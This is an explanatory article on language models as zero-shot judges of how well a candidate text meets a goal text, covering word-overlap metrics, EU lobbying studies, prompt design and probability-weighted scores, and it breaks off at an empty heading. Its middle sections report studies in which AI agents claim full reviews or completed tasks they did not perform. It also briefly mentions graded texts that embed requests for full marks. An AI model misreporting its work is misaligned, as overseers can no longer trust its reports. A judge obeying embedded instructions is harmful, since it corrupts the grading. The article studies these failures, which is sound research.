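# Language models as zero-shot judges of how well one text meets another's goals, and when their scores follow wording instead of substance

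## Language models as graders of one text against another

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People now also use language models as graders. They give the model one text that states what somebody wants and a second text to grade, and the model returns a number for how well the second meets the first. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

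Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop for a refund of the delivery charge and the date the money will arrive. The shop has a language model rate its draft reply from 0 to 10. The customer's request is the *goal text*, which states what is wanted, and the draft is the *candidate text*, which the model rates. A draft that grants the refund and says the money will arrive on Friday deserves a 10, and one that grants the refund without a date perhaps a 5 or 6. A third draft might thank the customer for writing about the delivery charge and assure them that the shop takes every refund, and the date the money will arrive, very seriously. It repeats most of the customer's words but neither grants the refund nor gives a date.

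The *substance* of a candidate text is the information, commitment or action in it that is requested in the goal text, however it is worded. *Lexical overlap* is the share of the goal text's words that also appear in the candidate text. The third draft has high lexical overlap with the goal text but no substance.

### What goes in and what comes out

The prompt contains the two texts, instructions and a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical example, which assigns the model the role of expert evaluator and the task of rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The question and the response come next, followed by instructions to write step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number. Some prompts require only the number.

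A *zero-shot judge* works only from such instructions. Its prompt contains no "shots", or worked examples, which here would be texts with the right score attached, and the model has not been trained on the particular grading task. Other models are specially trained as judges, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists several, including JudgeLM and Prometheus. A zero-shot judge is the easiest kind to set up because it needs only a general-purpose model and a paragraph of instructions.

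The shop wants a *pointwise score*, which a judge gives to one candidate text by itself. In pairwise judging, the model sees two candidates and picks the better one, and in listwise judging it ranks several at once. A pairwise verdict would help the shop choose between two drafts, but the better draft might still lack the date. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that pointwise scores matter most where somebody needs an absolute level, as in educational feedback and grading against a rubric. A *rubric* breaks a goal into separately judged criteria, usually with weights. The shop's rubric might give six points for the refund and four for the date.

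### Scores from shared words

Automatic grading of text predates language models of this kind and long relied on counting words. IBM researchers published BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations, and ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries. Both compare the candidate text with a reference, a good answer that a person has written beforehand. The reference takes the place of a goal text by giving one example of what is wanted.

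The simplest version of ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. Suppose the reference is "The shop will refund the delivery charge on Friday", which has nine words. The candidate "We are returning your shipping fee this Friday" is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only the word "Friday" with the reference and scores 1/9, or 0.11. Another candidate, "The shop will not refund the delivery charge on Friday", scores 9/9, or 1.00, because it contains all nine of the reference's words, even though it means the opposite.

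Matching longer word sequences helps less than one might hope. BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's single words that occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalizes candidates shorter than the reference. The false sentence has shares of 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, so its BLEU score is about 0.66. The paraphrase scores zero because it has no two-word sequence in common with the reference.

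The inventors of these measures did not intend them for single sentences. Chance differences in wording partly average out over thousands of translated sentences, and a translator has less freedom than someone writing a letter. The measures become less reliable as a task allows more good answers. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) notes that BLEU and ROUGE correlate poorly with human judgment for open-ended text.

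### Lobby groups and the policies they wanted

Political scientists had the same kind of grading task. A lobby group's position paper is the goal text because it states what the group wants, and the final policy, which may or may not grant it, is the candidate text. Scoring thousands of such pairs could show which kinds of groups tend to get their way. The European Commission, which drafts European Union laws, collects and publishes submissions from interest groups on many of its plans. These submissions became the main material for this work.

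Two programs did the counting. Wordscores needs reference texts whose political positions are already known; it gives each word a value according to how often it occurs in them, and places a new text by averaging the values of its words. Wordfish, from 2008, needs no reference texts. It models the number of times that word *j* occurs in document *i* as a random draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts, whose mean is

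λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ).

Here αᵢ adjusts for the length of the document and ψⱼ for how common the word is. The weight βⱼ measures how strongly the word separates one side from the other, and ωᵢ, the quantity of interest, is the document's position on a single line. The program estimates all four from a table of word counts. The table doesn't record word order, so "the limit should apply to vans and not to cars" and "the limit should apply to cars and not to vans" have identical entries.

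In *Interest group influence on EU policy-making*, Klüver (2009) applied Wordfish to interest groups' submissions on 15 Commission proposals. She measured the Commission's position in the consultation paper and again in the preamble of the later proposal, and counted a group as successful if the Commission had moved towards the group's position between the two. By this measure, the success rate was 52.4 per cent for sectional groups, which represent a section of society such as farmers, and 50.0 per cent for cause groups, which defend a principle such as environmental protection. The difference was not statistically significant. The method's main attraction was speed, since hand-coding so many texts would have taken a great deal of labour.

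The result measures a group's success, which Klüver defines as the sum of influence and luck, since the Commission may have wanted the same thing as the group all along. A position on a single line also cannot show which of a group's requests were met. Some groups repeated the Commission's consultation questions word for word in their submissions, and Klüver deleted these passages because quoting the Commission would automatically have made a group's position look closer to the Commission's.

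Researchers disagreed about whether word counts found the right positions even after such cleaning. Klüver (2009) compared Wordscores and Wordfish with hand-coding in a case study and found that the results correlated highly. Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) repeated the comparison on a consultation about carbon dioxide emissions from cars. They found relatively limited correspondence between the word-based and human estimates, which led to different conclusions about how successful the groups had been. Klüver (2015) replied that none of their objections prevents researchers from using the method successfully.

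In *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations* (2016), Egerod tried to find out when each side is right by hand-coding 151 documents from three financial consultations, line by line, and running Wordfish many times on different subsets of them. Wordfish agreed well with the hand-coding when the documents were similar in kind, long enough and numerous. Consultation documents are often too different in kind, since trade unions, banks and governments write about different things in different styles. Egerod also simulated using an error-prone measure of influence in the usual regression, and the estimated effects shrank towards zero. A finding of "no difference between groups", such as Klüver's, could therefore come from equal success or from a noisy measure.

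A decade later, the doubts had largely prevailed. *Innovative Computational Methods for Interest Group Research* (2025), a call for a conference panel of the European Consortium for Political Research, notes that word-frequency methods work poorly on technical and bureaucratic language, where meaning depends on phrasing, and that scholars of lobbying have often gone back to reading and coding by hand.

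### From counts to language models

Language models can compare texts by meaning, even when the wording differs. "Refund the delivery charge" and "return your shipping fee" appear in similar contexts in a model's training text, so the model learns to treat them alike. It can also recognize how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. In 2023, Liu and colleagues presented G-Eval, which scores text by prompting a model with a criterion, and Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to grade chatbots' answers. Within about two years, grading with language models had become a routine way to evaluate text.

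The second attraction is that the researcher can state the criterion in ordinary prose and change it by changing a sentence in the prompt. Wordfish, by contrast, finds whatever dimension best separates the word counts, and the researcher must work out afterwards what that dimension is.

*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) measures lobbying success with both an older method, word matching, and a newer one, a language model. It covers 482 regulatory initiatives of the European Commission for which the draft, the adopted text and the comments submitted between the two were public. For the first measure, Logeart isolated every five-word sequence that the Commission had added, deleted or altered, and counted a comment as successful if it contained at least one of them. For the second, GPT-4 followed zero-shot prompts in three steps. It listed the policy-relevant changes in each article,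 with instructions to ignore purely stylistic ones; it extracted the requests from each comment; and it answered whether those requests had led to changes entirely, partially or not at all. Logeart counted a comment as successful if the Commission had met at least one request.

| Author of the comment | Comments | Successful by word match | Successful by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associations | 2,580 | 35.4% | 15.0% |
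| Companies | 2,835 | 27.9% | 12.2% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 1,141 | 24.4% | 13.5% |
| Environmental organisations | 160 | 23.8% | 20.6% |
| Trade unions | 113 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| All organisations, including types not shown | 8,319 | 29.0% | 13.1% |

The word match counts more than twice as many successes as GPT-4 and ranks the groups differently. Environmental organisations come sixth of nine types by word match and first by GPT-4, although their figure is rough because it rests on only 160 comments. The word match may count more successes partly because it treats a comment as successful when the comment quotes a passage to defend it and the Commission then deletes that passage. It can also undercount, since it misses any request that the Commission granted in its own words.

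None of this proves that GPT-4's judgements were correct. Logeart read a random sample of the comments that GPT-4 had marked as successful, and found that many of the commenters had won an exemption for their own sector or a later starting date. But the paper gives no error rate against human coders, and a sample of comments marked as successful cannot show how many successes GPT-4 missed. The choice of method hardly affected the answer to Logeart's main question. Among otherwise similar comments, those from organisations that had met with senior Commission officials had about 29 per cent higher odds of success by either measure.

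The more recent *DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark that compares language models' comments on proposed US regulations with human comments, grading content and style separately. To measure whose side a model's comments take, a judge labels their claims as the same as those of human commenters or as opposing them. The score for each stakeholder group is the number of "same" labels divided by the total number of "same" and opposing labels. Opposing claims about the same provision usually share most of their vocabulary, so a word count would have trouble telling them apart.

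Search companies now use zero-shot judges to rate how well a page answers a query. AI developers use them to grade answers against rubrics, and social scientists use them to code party manifestos and other political texts. Developers also use the judges' scores as rewards in training, so a model learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

When a score comes from matching words, anyone can list the words that produced it. Logeart calls that method transparent and the GPT-4 measure a black box, a term that fits language-model judges in general. These models learned from text in which good answers usually repeat words from the question, so shared vocabulary is a real clue to relevance, and a model could rely on it without anyone being able to tell from the score. The shop's third draft, which lacks the refund and the date, can test whether a judge does so. A low score would show that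 the judge responded to those omissions, while a high score would show that it still depends on the shared words that made BLEU and Wordfish unreliable, but in a way that is harder to detect. Experiments are needed to find out which happens, how often and under what conditions.

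## What it means for a text to meet a goal

An experiment cannot show that a judge scores a text too highly unless someone has first decided what score the text deserves. The right score depends on its purpose, because "How well does this text meet the goal?" can mean at least six things.

"Meeting a goal" can be read in six ways. On the *topic* reading, a candidate text scores well if it is about the same subject as the goal text. On the *wording* reading, it scores well if it uses the same words. On the *endorsement* reading, it scores well if its writer supports the goal, and on the *claim* reading, if the writer claims to have met it. On the *substance* reading, it must contain what the goal text requires. A reader can judge these five from the two texts, but not the *outcome* reading, which is whether the goal has been met in the world.

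### Four replies to one request

In this invented example, a parents' association sends four local councils the same request in January: "Test every primary school's drinking water for lead by June and publish the results." The councils reply in July.

- Success in different words: "In March, a laboratory checked the taps at all 60 of our schools for five- to eleven-year-olds. Each site's lead reading is on our website."
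- Pledge: "We pledge our full support for the call to test every primary school's drinking water for lead by June and publish the results."
- False report: "We have met the goal on lead in drinking water in full, and every primary school can be proud of the results."
- Partial success: "By June we had tested the drinking water at 30 of our 60 primary schools for lead and published the results."

The success and the partial success are true. The councils behind the pledge and the false report have tested nothing. On a scale from 0 to 10, the replies deserve these scores:

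| Reading | Success | Pledge | False report | Partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wording | 2.1 | 10 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Endorsement | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Claim | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Substance | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Outcome | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each wording score is the fraction of the request's 14 words that the text contains, scaled to 10. The success shares only "the", "for" and "lead" with the request, so it gets 2.1, while the pledge contains all 14 words and gets 10. Some of the other scores are debatable. The false report gets 5 for endorsement because pride in the results implies approval without stating it. The partial success gets half marks for half the schools, but a reader who takes "every" strictly would give it 0 for substance and outcome.

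Under the wording reading, the pledge ranks first and the success last, the reverse of what the parents would want. A judge that averaged the five text-based readings would do little better. It would give the replies 6.4, 6.0, 6.1 and 5.4, in the order of the table. These scores are almost equal, and the honest partial success comes last, behind the replies from a council that did nothing and one that lied.

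Substance and outcome scores agree in the table, but they can differ. If the false report also contained an invented test date and reading for each school, its substance score would rise to 10 while its outcome score stayed at 0. What counts as substance also depends on the request. If the parents had asked only for a binding promise to test, a reply with such a promise would have deserved a 10 before anyone tested the water. Lobby groups often make requests like this, which a policy can meet by containing the right clause.

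Asking the judge for six separate scores may not produce six separate measurements. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 language models that scored essays on several traits, and looked for spillover from one trait to another. After correcting for real differences in quality, it found an average correlation of 0.26 between scores for different traits, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models. For trained human raters, the correlation ranged from about zero on one set of essays to 0.26 elsewhere.

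### Same words, same topic, same idea

In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) had to separate several of these readings to find out whether comments on pupils' work express the same idea. They first worked with teachers to define the kind of similarity that mattered. For essay feedback, it was the change suggested in a comment, whatever the comment's tone or length. Experts then picked the odd one out from sets of three comments. The researchers used the Hellinger distance to compare the experts' choices with those of automated methods. This distance is 0 when two sets of choices match perfectly and 1 when they have nothing in common.

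On comments about mathematical reasoning, uniform guessing and the word-matching measure BLEU both had a distance of 0.650 from the experts' judgments. Two methods that compare topics did little better, at 0.619 and 0.639, because most of the comments discussed the same broad topic. GPT-4.1, as a zero-shot judge, came closest at 0.541. It matched the experts' majority choice on 70.6% of the sets they found easy and 44.1% of those they found hard, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

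Nam and colleagues also rewrote two comments in a more formal style without changing their content. Similarity scores from five methods based on text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, rose by 17% to 82%, while scores from two language-model judges changed by only 5% and 2%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of comments.

A writer can also include words in a text without endorsing them. A council could reply, "The parents' association has asked us to test every primary school's drinking water for lead by June and publish the results." This sentence repeats the whole request without supporting it or committing the council to act.

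Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found that one of his own results did not hold because his judge had missed this distinction. He had teams of three AI agents plan a trip, gave one agent the wrong destination, and had the judge flag every statement that conflicted with the facts. Errors seemed to spread when the agents could read each other's messages. But when an agent reported the error by writing that the booking record named the wrong city, the judge counted that report as an error too.

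Rodrigues then had three language models label who asserted each wrong value. Sharing messages raised the error rate by 0.20 when he counted every mention of a wrong value. When he counted only values that an agent asserted as its own, the change was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same judges produced both figures, so the difference comes from what he asked them to count. However, no human has validated the labels, and the outputs come from one experimental setup.

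### Claims and outcomes

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They provide good evidence on how far claims and outcomes diverge, because researchers can compare an agent's final report with a record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 52.8% of those runs its report explicitly claimed a full review.

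The same happens with physical tasks. In *RUIBench* (2026), the agents Claude Code and Codex operated robots and claimed completion at the end of 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively. The agent's own camera images often showed the failure. For coding agents, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected as overstated success, most often unfinished work presented as complete.

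Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' reports with the records of their work and found nine that the records contradicted, all of them claiming completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge that ranks a confident claim above an honest admission of partial success favors the less reliable kind of report.

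The remedy is to check the facts outside the text. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), accepting agents' own reports led to 21 false completions in 56 trials, and checking the system's actual state at the time of the report reduced that number to one. The parents could similarly look for the readings on the council's website and ask the laboratory whether they are real.

### ResearchFlow-Eval

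*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded claimed and demonstrated success separately. The study tested nine AI systems that carry out whole research projects, from the literature review to the finished paper. The main task came from a published study on decoding movement from brain recordings. The researchers listed ten claims for a successful project to establish, and set a success criterion for each before running any system. One claim was that the decoder still works when some of the recorded neural units are lost. Its criterion was that the decoder keep at least 60% of its original score with only 20% of the units left.

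While it worked, each system logged the claims it considered established. The log was designed to expose any later change to earlier entries. Afterwards a judge, Claude Opus 5, examined the code, records and results and marked each claim as met or unmet, giving no credit for the system's own declarations of success.

In the first run, the nine systems reported success on 37 of 90 claims, and the judge found 14 met. The two systems with the highest overall scores, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each reported eight successes, but one met three criteria and the other met four. ARIS and Orchestra, which add research skills to the older GPT-5.5, also each reported eight successes but met one criterion. Two other systems met one more criterion than they reported.

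Some of the reported successes were for easier experiments than the required ones. For the claim about lost units, GPT-5.6 Sol tested the decoder only with 70% of the units left, so it had no evidence about performance with 20% left. A careful reader can find this gap between claim and substance if the criterion is precise and the reader has the records as well as the summary.

The count of demonstrated successes still depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra, as a second judge of the same first run, counted only five claims as met. Claude Opus 5's scores for the second run also contradict its verdicts. It gave two systems full marks for completing all ten claims but recorded only three claims as met for each, although the rubric reserves full marks for claims that meet their criterion. The gap between reported and demonstrated success is large enough to remain despite this uncertainty, but the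 detailed comparison comes from a single research project.

### Vague and disputed goals

In the parents' request, "by June" could mean before 1 June or before the end of the month. A council that tested every school on 20 June deserves a 10 on the second reading and less on the first. "Drinking water" is unclear in a different way. Everyone knows what it means, but it is unclear whether it includes the art room tap, which some children drink from.

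*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a phrase has several distinct meanings, as "by June" does, from vagueness, where a single meaning has blurred edges, as with "drinking water". The paper uses *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. A judge that must return a single number is especially prone to this. Its score then depends partly on an interpretation of the goal that nobody sees, though it appears to measure only the reply.

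A more detailed rubric helps but may not settle every case. The parents can define "by June", but a borderline tap may turn up however carefully they define "drinking water". Agreement among judges does not solve the problem either, because they may all have made the same questionable choice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often ambiguity collapse occurs. As one remedy, they describe having a model apply several paraphrases of the same policy to a case and pass the case to a person if the verdicts differ. In such a system, a score that changes with the phrasing of the goal is useful because it can be a sign that the goal is unclear.

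When a goal is unclear, a text may deserve a set of scores instead of a single one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose that raters select every answer they find reasonable. Raters usually must choose one answer, so two raters who both find 5 and 10 defensible may choose differently and appear to disagree. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using ratings that allowed several answers.

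### Goals met by luck

Suppose the council that made the pledge did nothing, but the local water company tested every school in May and put the results online. The outcome score rises from 0 to 10. The substance score stays at 0, because the council's reply still contains no test and no results.

Whether the council itself met the goal depends on how one reads the request. "Test every primary school's drinking water" is an instruction to the council, which ignored it. If the parents had written "We want to know whether the water is safe", the water company's results would have met their goal. Political scientists face the same choice when they measure lobbying success, and Klüver deliberately counted influence and luck together.

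An agent that reads only some of the files may still find everything important by luck. Smyth and colleagues therefore counted an agent's claim of a full review as false if it had skipped any files, even if the review itself was correct. They also planted defects in the files to see what agents missed by skipping some. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

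A judge also needs instructions for scoring good work that fails. In ResearchFlow-Eval, a complete and sound experiment whose result misses the criterion earns three of the four points for claim completion, although the claim counts as unmet.

### When the wording is the substance

A judge's score should sometimes change when the wording does. A regulation stating that a council "shall test" the water creates a duty, while "may test" gives the council a choice, so only the first meets the goal of a group that asked for a duty. Some goals require exact words, such as a prescribed safety warning or an amendment to a particular sentence, and matching words is a sensible way to score these.

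The choice between near-synonyms can matter just as much, because a substitution that would be harmless in a letter can decide who pays under a contract. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss *Snell*, an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, one of the judges, asked ChatGPT, which answered yes to some prompts and no to others. If the policy had used "gardening" instead, the parties would have had a different argument.

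The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to whether it should affect the score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing two words about quantity can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it the same. Whether an edit should affect the score also depends on the criterion. Making a text more formal should affect its score for tone but not for accuracy.

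### Tracking wording

Chen and colleagues set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict on a text must stay the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and it must change after an edit that changes the correct verdict. Researchers usually check only the first condition, which a judge could satisfy by giving every text the same score.

To check both, Chen and colleagues had seven language models judge whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. When set to be about equally stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not matter, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should. A judge can therefore ignore harmless rewording and still miss most real changes, though these figures may not carry over to judging whether a text meets a goal.

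Applied to goals, the two conditions mean that a judge *tracks wording* if its score changes when an edit changes the words but not the substance, or stays the same when an edit removes the substance but keeps the words. A score counts as changed only if the difference is larger than the judge's ordinary variation on an unedited text. If the goal requires exact words, changing them also changes the substance, so a change in score is appropriate.

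Rewording the councils' replies can test both halves of the definition. The success could read, "We tested every primary school's drinking water for lead in March and published the results on our website." It would then share ten words with the request instead of three but report the same achievement, so its score should not rise. In the partial success, "had tested" could become "had hoped to test", and "published" could become "publish". The reply would then share twelve words with the request instead of ten but no longer report any tests, so its score should fall from 5 to 0.

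## How a prompt produces a score

A judge's prompt specifies what the model should look for and how it should express the result, so it partly determines how closely the judge tracks wording. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) label four parts of a zero-shot prompt for grading computer code: the task description, the evaluation criteria, the evaluation steps and the data. Prompts for other kinds of text have much the same structure.

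### The parts of a prompt

The task description often gives the model a role, such as expert evaluator, and names the thing to rate. The criterion narrows the task to one quality, such as correctness, and ideally defines what counts as evidence for it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict and a lenient rule for this. Under the strict rule, the judge counts a requirement as met only if the text shows it directly. Under the lenient rule, the judge also counts a requirement that the text as a whole reasonably supports. If the furniture shop wrote "We'll make sure you aren't out of pocket", a lenient judge could count the refund as granted, but a strict one could not.

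The evaluation steps are usually to read the goal text, compare the candidate text with it and assign a score. In *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the model writes these steps from the task description and the criterion, and the researchers then add them to the prompt. The steps made only a small difference. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them. A rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the texts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

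The data are the goal text and the candidate text. The model receives the whole prompt as one stretch of text, so labels or markers have to show where each text begins and ends. The candidate text can also contain its own instructions, such as a request for full marks, so in one of their prompts Zhang and colleagues describe it as untrusted content and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it.

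A scale needs descriptions of its levels, because a score such as 6 out of 10 has no clear meaning without them. No single scale length is best in every case. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each scale's scores agreed best with human ratings in at least one combination. Scale length can also affect how consistently a judge scores the same text.

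The prompt ends with the output format, such as a number alone, a number on the last line or a set of labelled fields. A program then searches the model's answer for the number but sometimes finds none. Some researchers exclude these answers, which matters little if the failures are rare and random. In the relevance experiments described next, the program failed to read no more than 1.89% of each judge's labels for ordinary passages, but it failed to read about half of Claude 3 Haiku's labels for one set of nonsense passages. An average of the remaining labels may misrepresent that judge.

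### Three prompts for search relevance

In search, the goal text is a query and the candidate text is a passage from a web page. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested three zero-shot prompts with the same scale:

- 3: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2: the passage has some answer, but it is unclear or hidden among other information.
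- 1: the passage seems related to the query but does not answer it.
- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.

These descriptions separate topic from substance, since a passage that is only on topic should get no more than 1. The shop's draft that repeats the customer's words without granting anything would also get a 1. A bare instruction to rate relevance from 0 to 3 would leave the score for such a text up to the model.

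The basic prompt contains the scale, the query, the passage and an instruction to return only a number. It is the cheapest of the three prompts, but words from the query mislead the model most easily when it is used. The rationale prompt tells the model to act as an expert judge and explain its reasoning before giving the label on the last line. The explanation makes each label more expensive because providers charge for the text a model writes.

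The utility prompt instructs the model to imagine writing a report on the subject and to judge whether the passage would be useful for it. The model first considers the intent behind the query, then gives sub-scores for how well the passage matches that intent (M) and how trustworthy the page is (T). It then gives an overall score (O) and returns the three numbers without any reasoning. The prompt has no formula for combining M and T into O, so the weight given to trustworthiness depends on the model and may vary between passages.

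The utility prompt also defines a score of 1 in two conflicting ways. On the scale, 1 means the passage does not answer the query, but a later instruction is to give a 1 if any of the information would be useful in the report. A passage with a single useful fact could therefore get a 1 or a 2. The conflict probably arose because Alaofi and colleagues adapted the prompt from an earlier one with a three-point scale.

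### From probabilities to a score

A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. When it reaches the score, it usually assigns some probability to several numbers.

Suppose a judge rates one of the shop's drafts from 1 to 5, and the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The simplest method takes the most likely token, which gives a 4. The alternative is the probability-weighted score from G-Eval,

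s = Σ i × p(i),

where *i* is a possible score and *p(i)* is its probability. Here it gives 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2.

Liu, Iter and colleagues used this formula because one score dominated on some tasks, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and because the models usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt called for decimals. Many texts therefore received the same score. Weighting each score by its probability raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

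*TrustJudge* (2025) explains the gain by noting that taking only the most likely score discards information. If another draft has probabilities of 0.3 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5, its most likely score is also 4, but its weighted score is 3.8. Using only the most likely score would rate the two drafts equally, although the probabilities lean upwards from 4 for one and downwards for the other.

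The probabilities of the allowed scores may add up to less than 1, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens, such as the beginning of a sentence. The usual remedy is to divide each by their total. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for yes/no verdicts, after adding the probabilities of different tokens that express the same answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.5, "YES" 0.1 and "No" 0.15, the score is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8.

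Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods more widely in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). They used pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one, and checked whether four language models gave that answer the higher score. The probability-weighted score (the mean of the distribution) beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the most likely score raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

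Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from breaking ties. Its most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. The mean was higher for the better answer in 72% of those pairs, which adds about 3.7 points. Using the mean is therefore most useful for ranking similar texts, and less useful when the shop only needs to know whether a draft includes a date.

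A weighted score can also be one that no reading of the goal supports. If parents asked a council to test every school by June and it tested them all on 20 June, a judge might give equal probability to a 10, reading "by June" as by the end of the month, and a 5, reading it as before the month began. The weighted score would be 7.5, which looks like a moderately good result but reflects an unclear deadline. The full set of probabilities would show the split between 10 and 5.

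### Hidden probabilities and long reasoning

A researcher who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read all of its token probabilities. Companies that offer models over the internet often restrict access to these probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* reports that one commercial interface shows only the 20 most likely tokens. Twenty tokens are enough for a yes/no verdict but cannot cover every score from 0 to 100.

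Other interfaces do not return these probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, lists the field for them as always empty. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users report an error message that reasoning models do not support them, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

Long reasoning makes the probabilities less informative even when they are visible. If a model has just written that the reply lacks a date and deserves a 5, the next token is almost certain to be "5". The probability then shows how well the score follows from that reasoning, not whether the model might have reasoned differently and arrived at a 7. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o explain itself briefly before scoring, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from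 0 to 1. The advantage of the mean over the most likely score fell from 4.0 percentage points to 2.3.

Users often cannot switch off reasoning in the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning settings from low to max, and according to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6.1 Sol does not support "none" or "minimal" either. Probability weighting, which worked well with the models of 2023 and 2024, is therefore hard to use with many of the strongest judges of 2026.

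The alternative is to run the same prompt several times and average the scores. Liu, Iter and colleagues did this with GPT-4, whose interface did not show the probabilities. They drew 20 answers at a temperature of 1, where the model picks each token according to its probability. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so the runs would be nearly identical.

The average of repeated runs approximates the weighted score. For the draft with a weighted score of 4.2, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average of *n* runs has a standard error of 0.6/√n, which is about 0.27 for 5 runs and 0.13 for 20. Repeated runs also have an advantage over reading the probabilities once, because each run can contain different reasoning. However, 20 runs cost about 20 times as much as one, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

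Averaging scores from several different models has limited benefit because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Liu, James and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six small judges. At that correlation, if the judges' errors were equally large, averaging all six would make the typical error only about 10% smaller than a single judge's, compared with about 59% smaller if the errors were independent.

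### Scoring by criteria

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the candidate text meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts:

R = Σ w(k)m(k) / Σ w(k).

Here *w(k)* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *m(k)* is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose the shop gives a weight of 5 to granting the refund, 3 to stating the date and 2 to naming the method of payment. A reply that promises to refund the customer's card but gives no date meets the first and third criteria, so its score is (5 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7.

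Unlike a single score of 7 out of 10, this result comes with a list of what is missing. But the score depends on how finely the shop divides the goal. Under Zhang and colleagues' prompt for true/false verdicts, a criterion is unmet if the text meets only some of its requirements. If the shop merged the date and the method of payment into one criterion with a weight of 5, the same reply would therefore score 0.5. A judge that rates each criterion from 0 to 10 reduces this effect, since *m(k)* can then be a fraction. If the judge gave the merged criterion half marks, the reply would score 0.75.

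Some rubrics also list faults, which carry negative weights. Suppose the shop adds a criterion with a weight of −2 for a promise that it cannot keep. The weights now add up to 8, so dividing by their sum would give a perfect reply 10/8, or 1.25. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the sum of the positive weights only. A perfect reply then scores 1, and the reply that scored 0.7 drops to 0.5 if it contains such a promise.

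Negative criteria are easy to misread, because "true" means that the fault is present. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' prompt, a user asks whether smoking is good for them and is told that it is bad. The answer is accurate, so the verdict on "fails to give the user accurate information" should be false. The prompt contains three such examples, so the judge is not strictly zero-shot, although it sees no graded answers to the question at hand.

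### Matching key points

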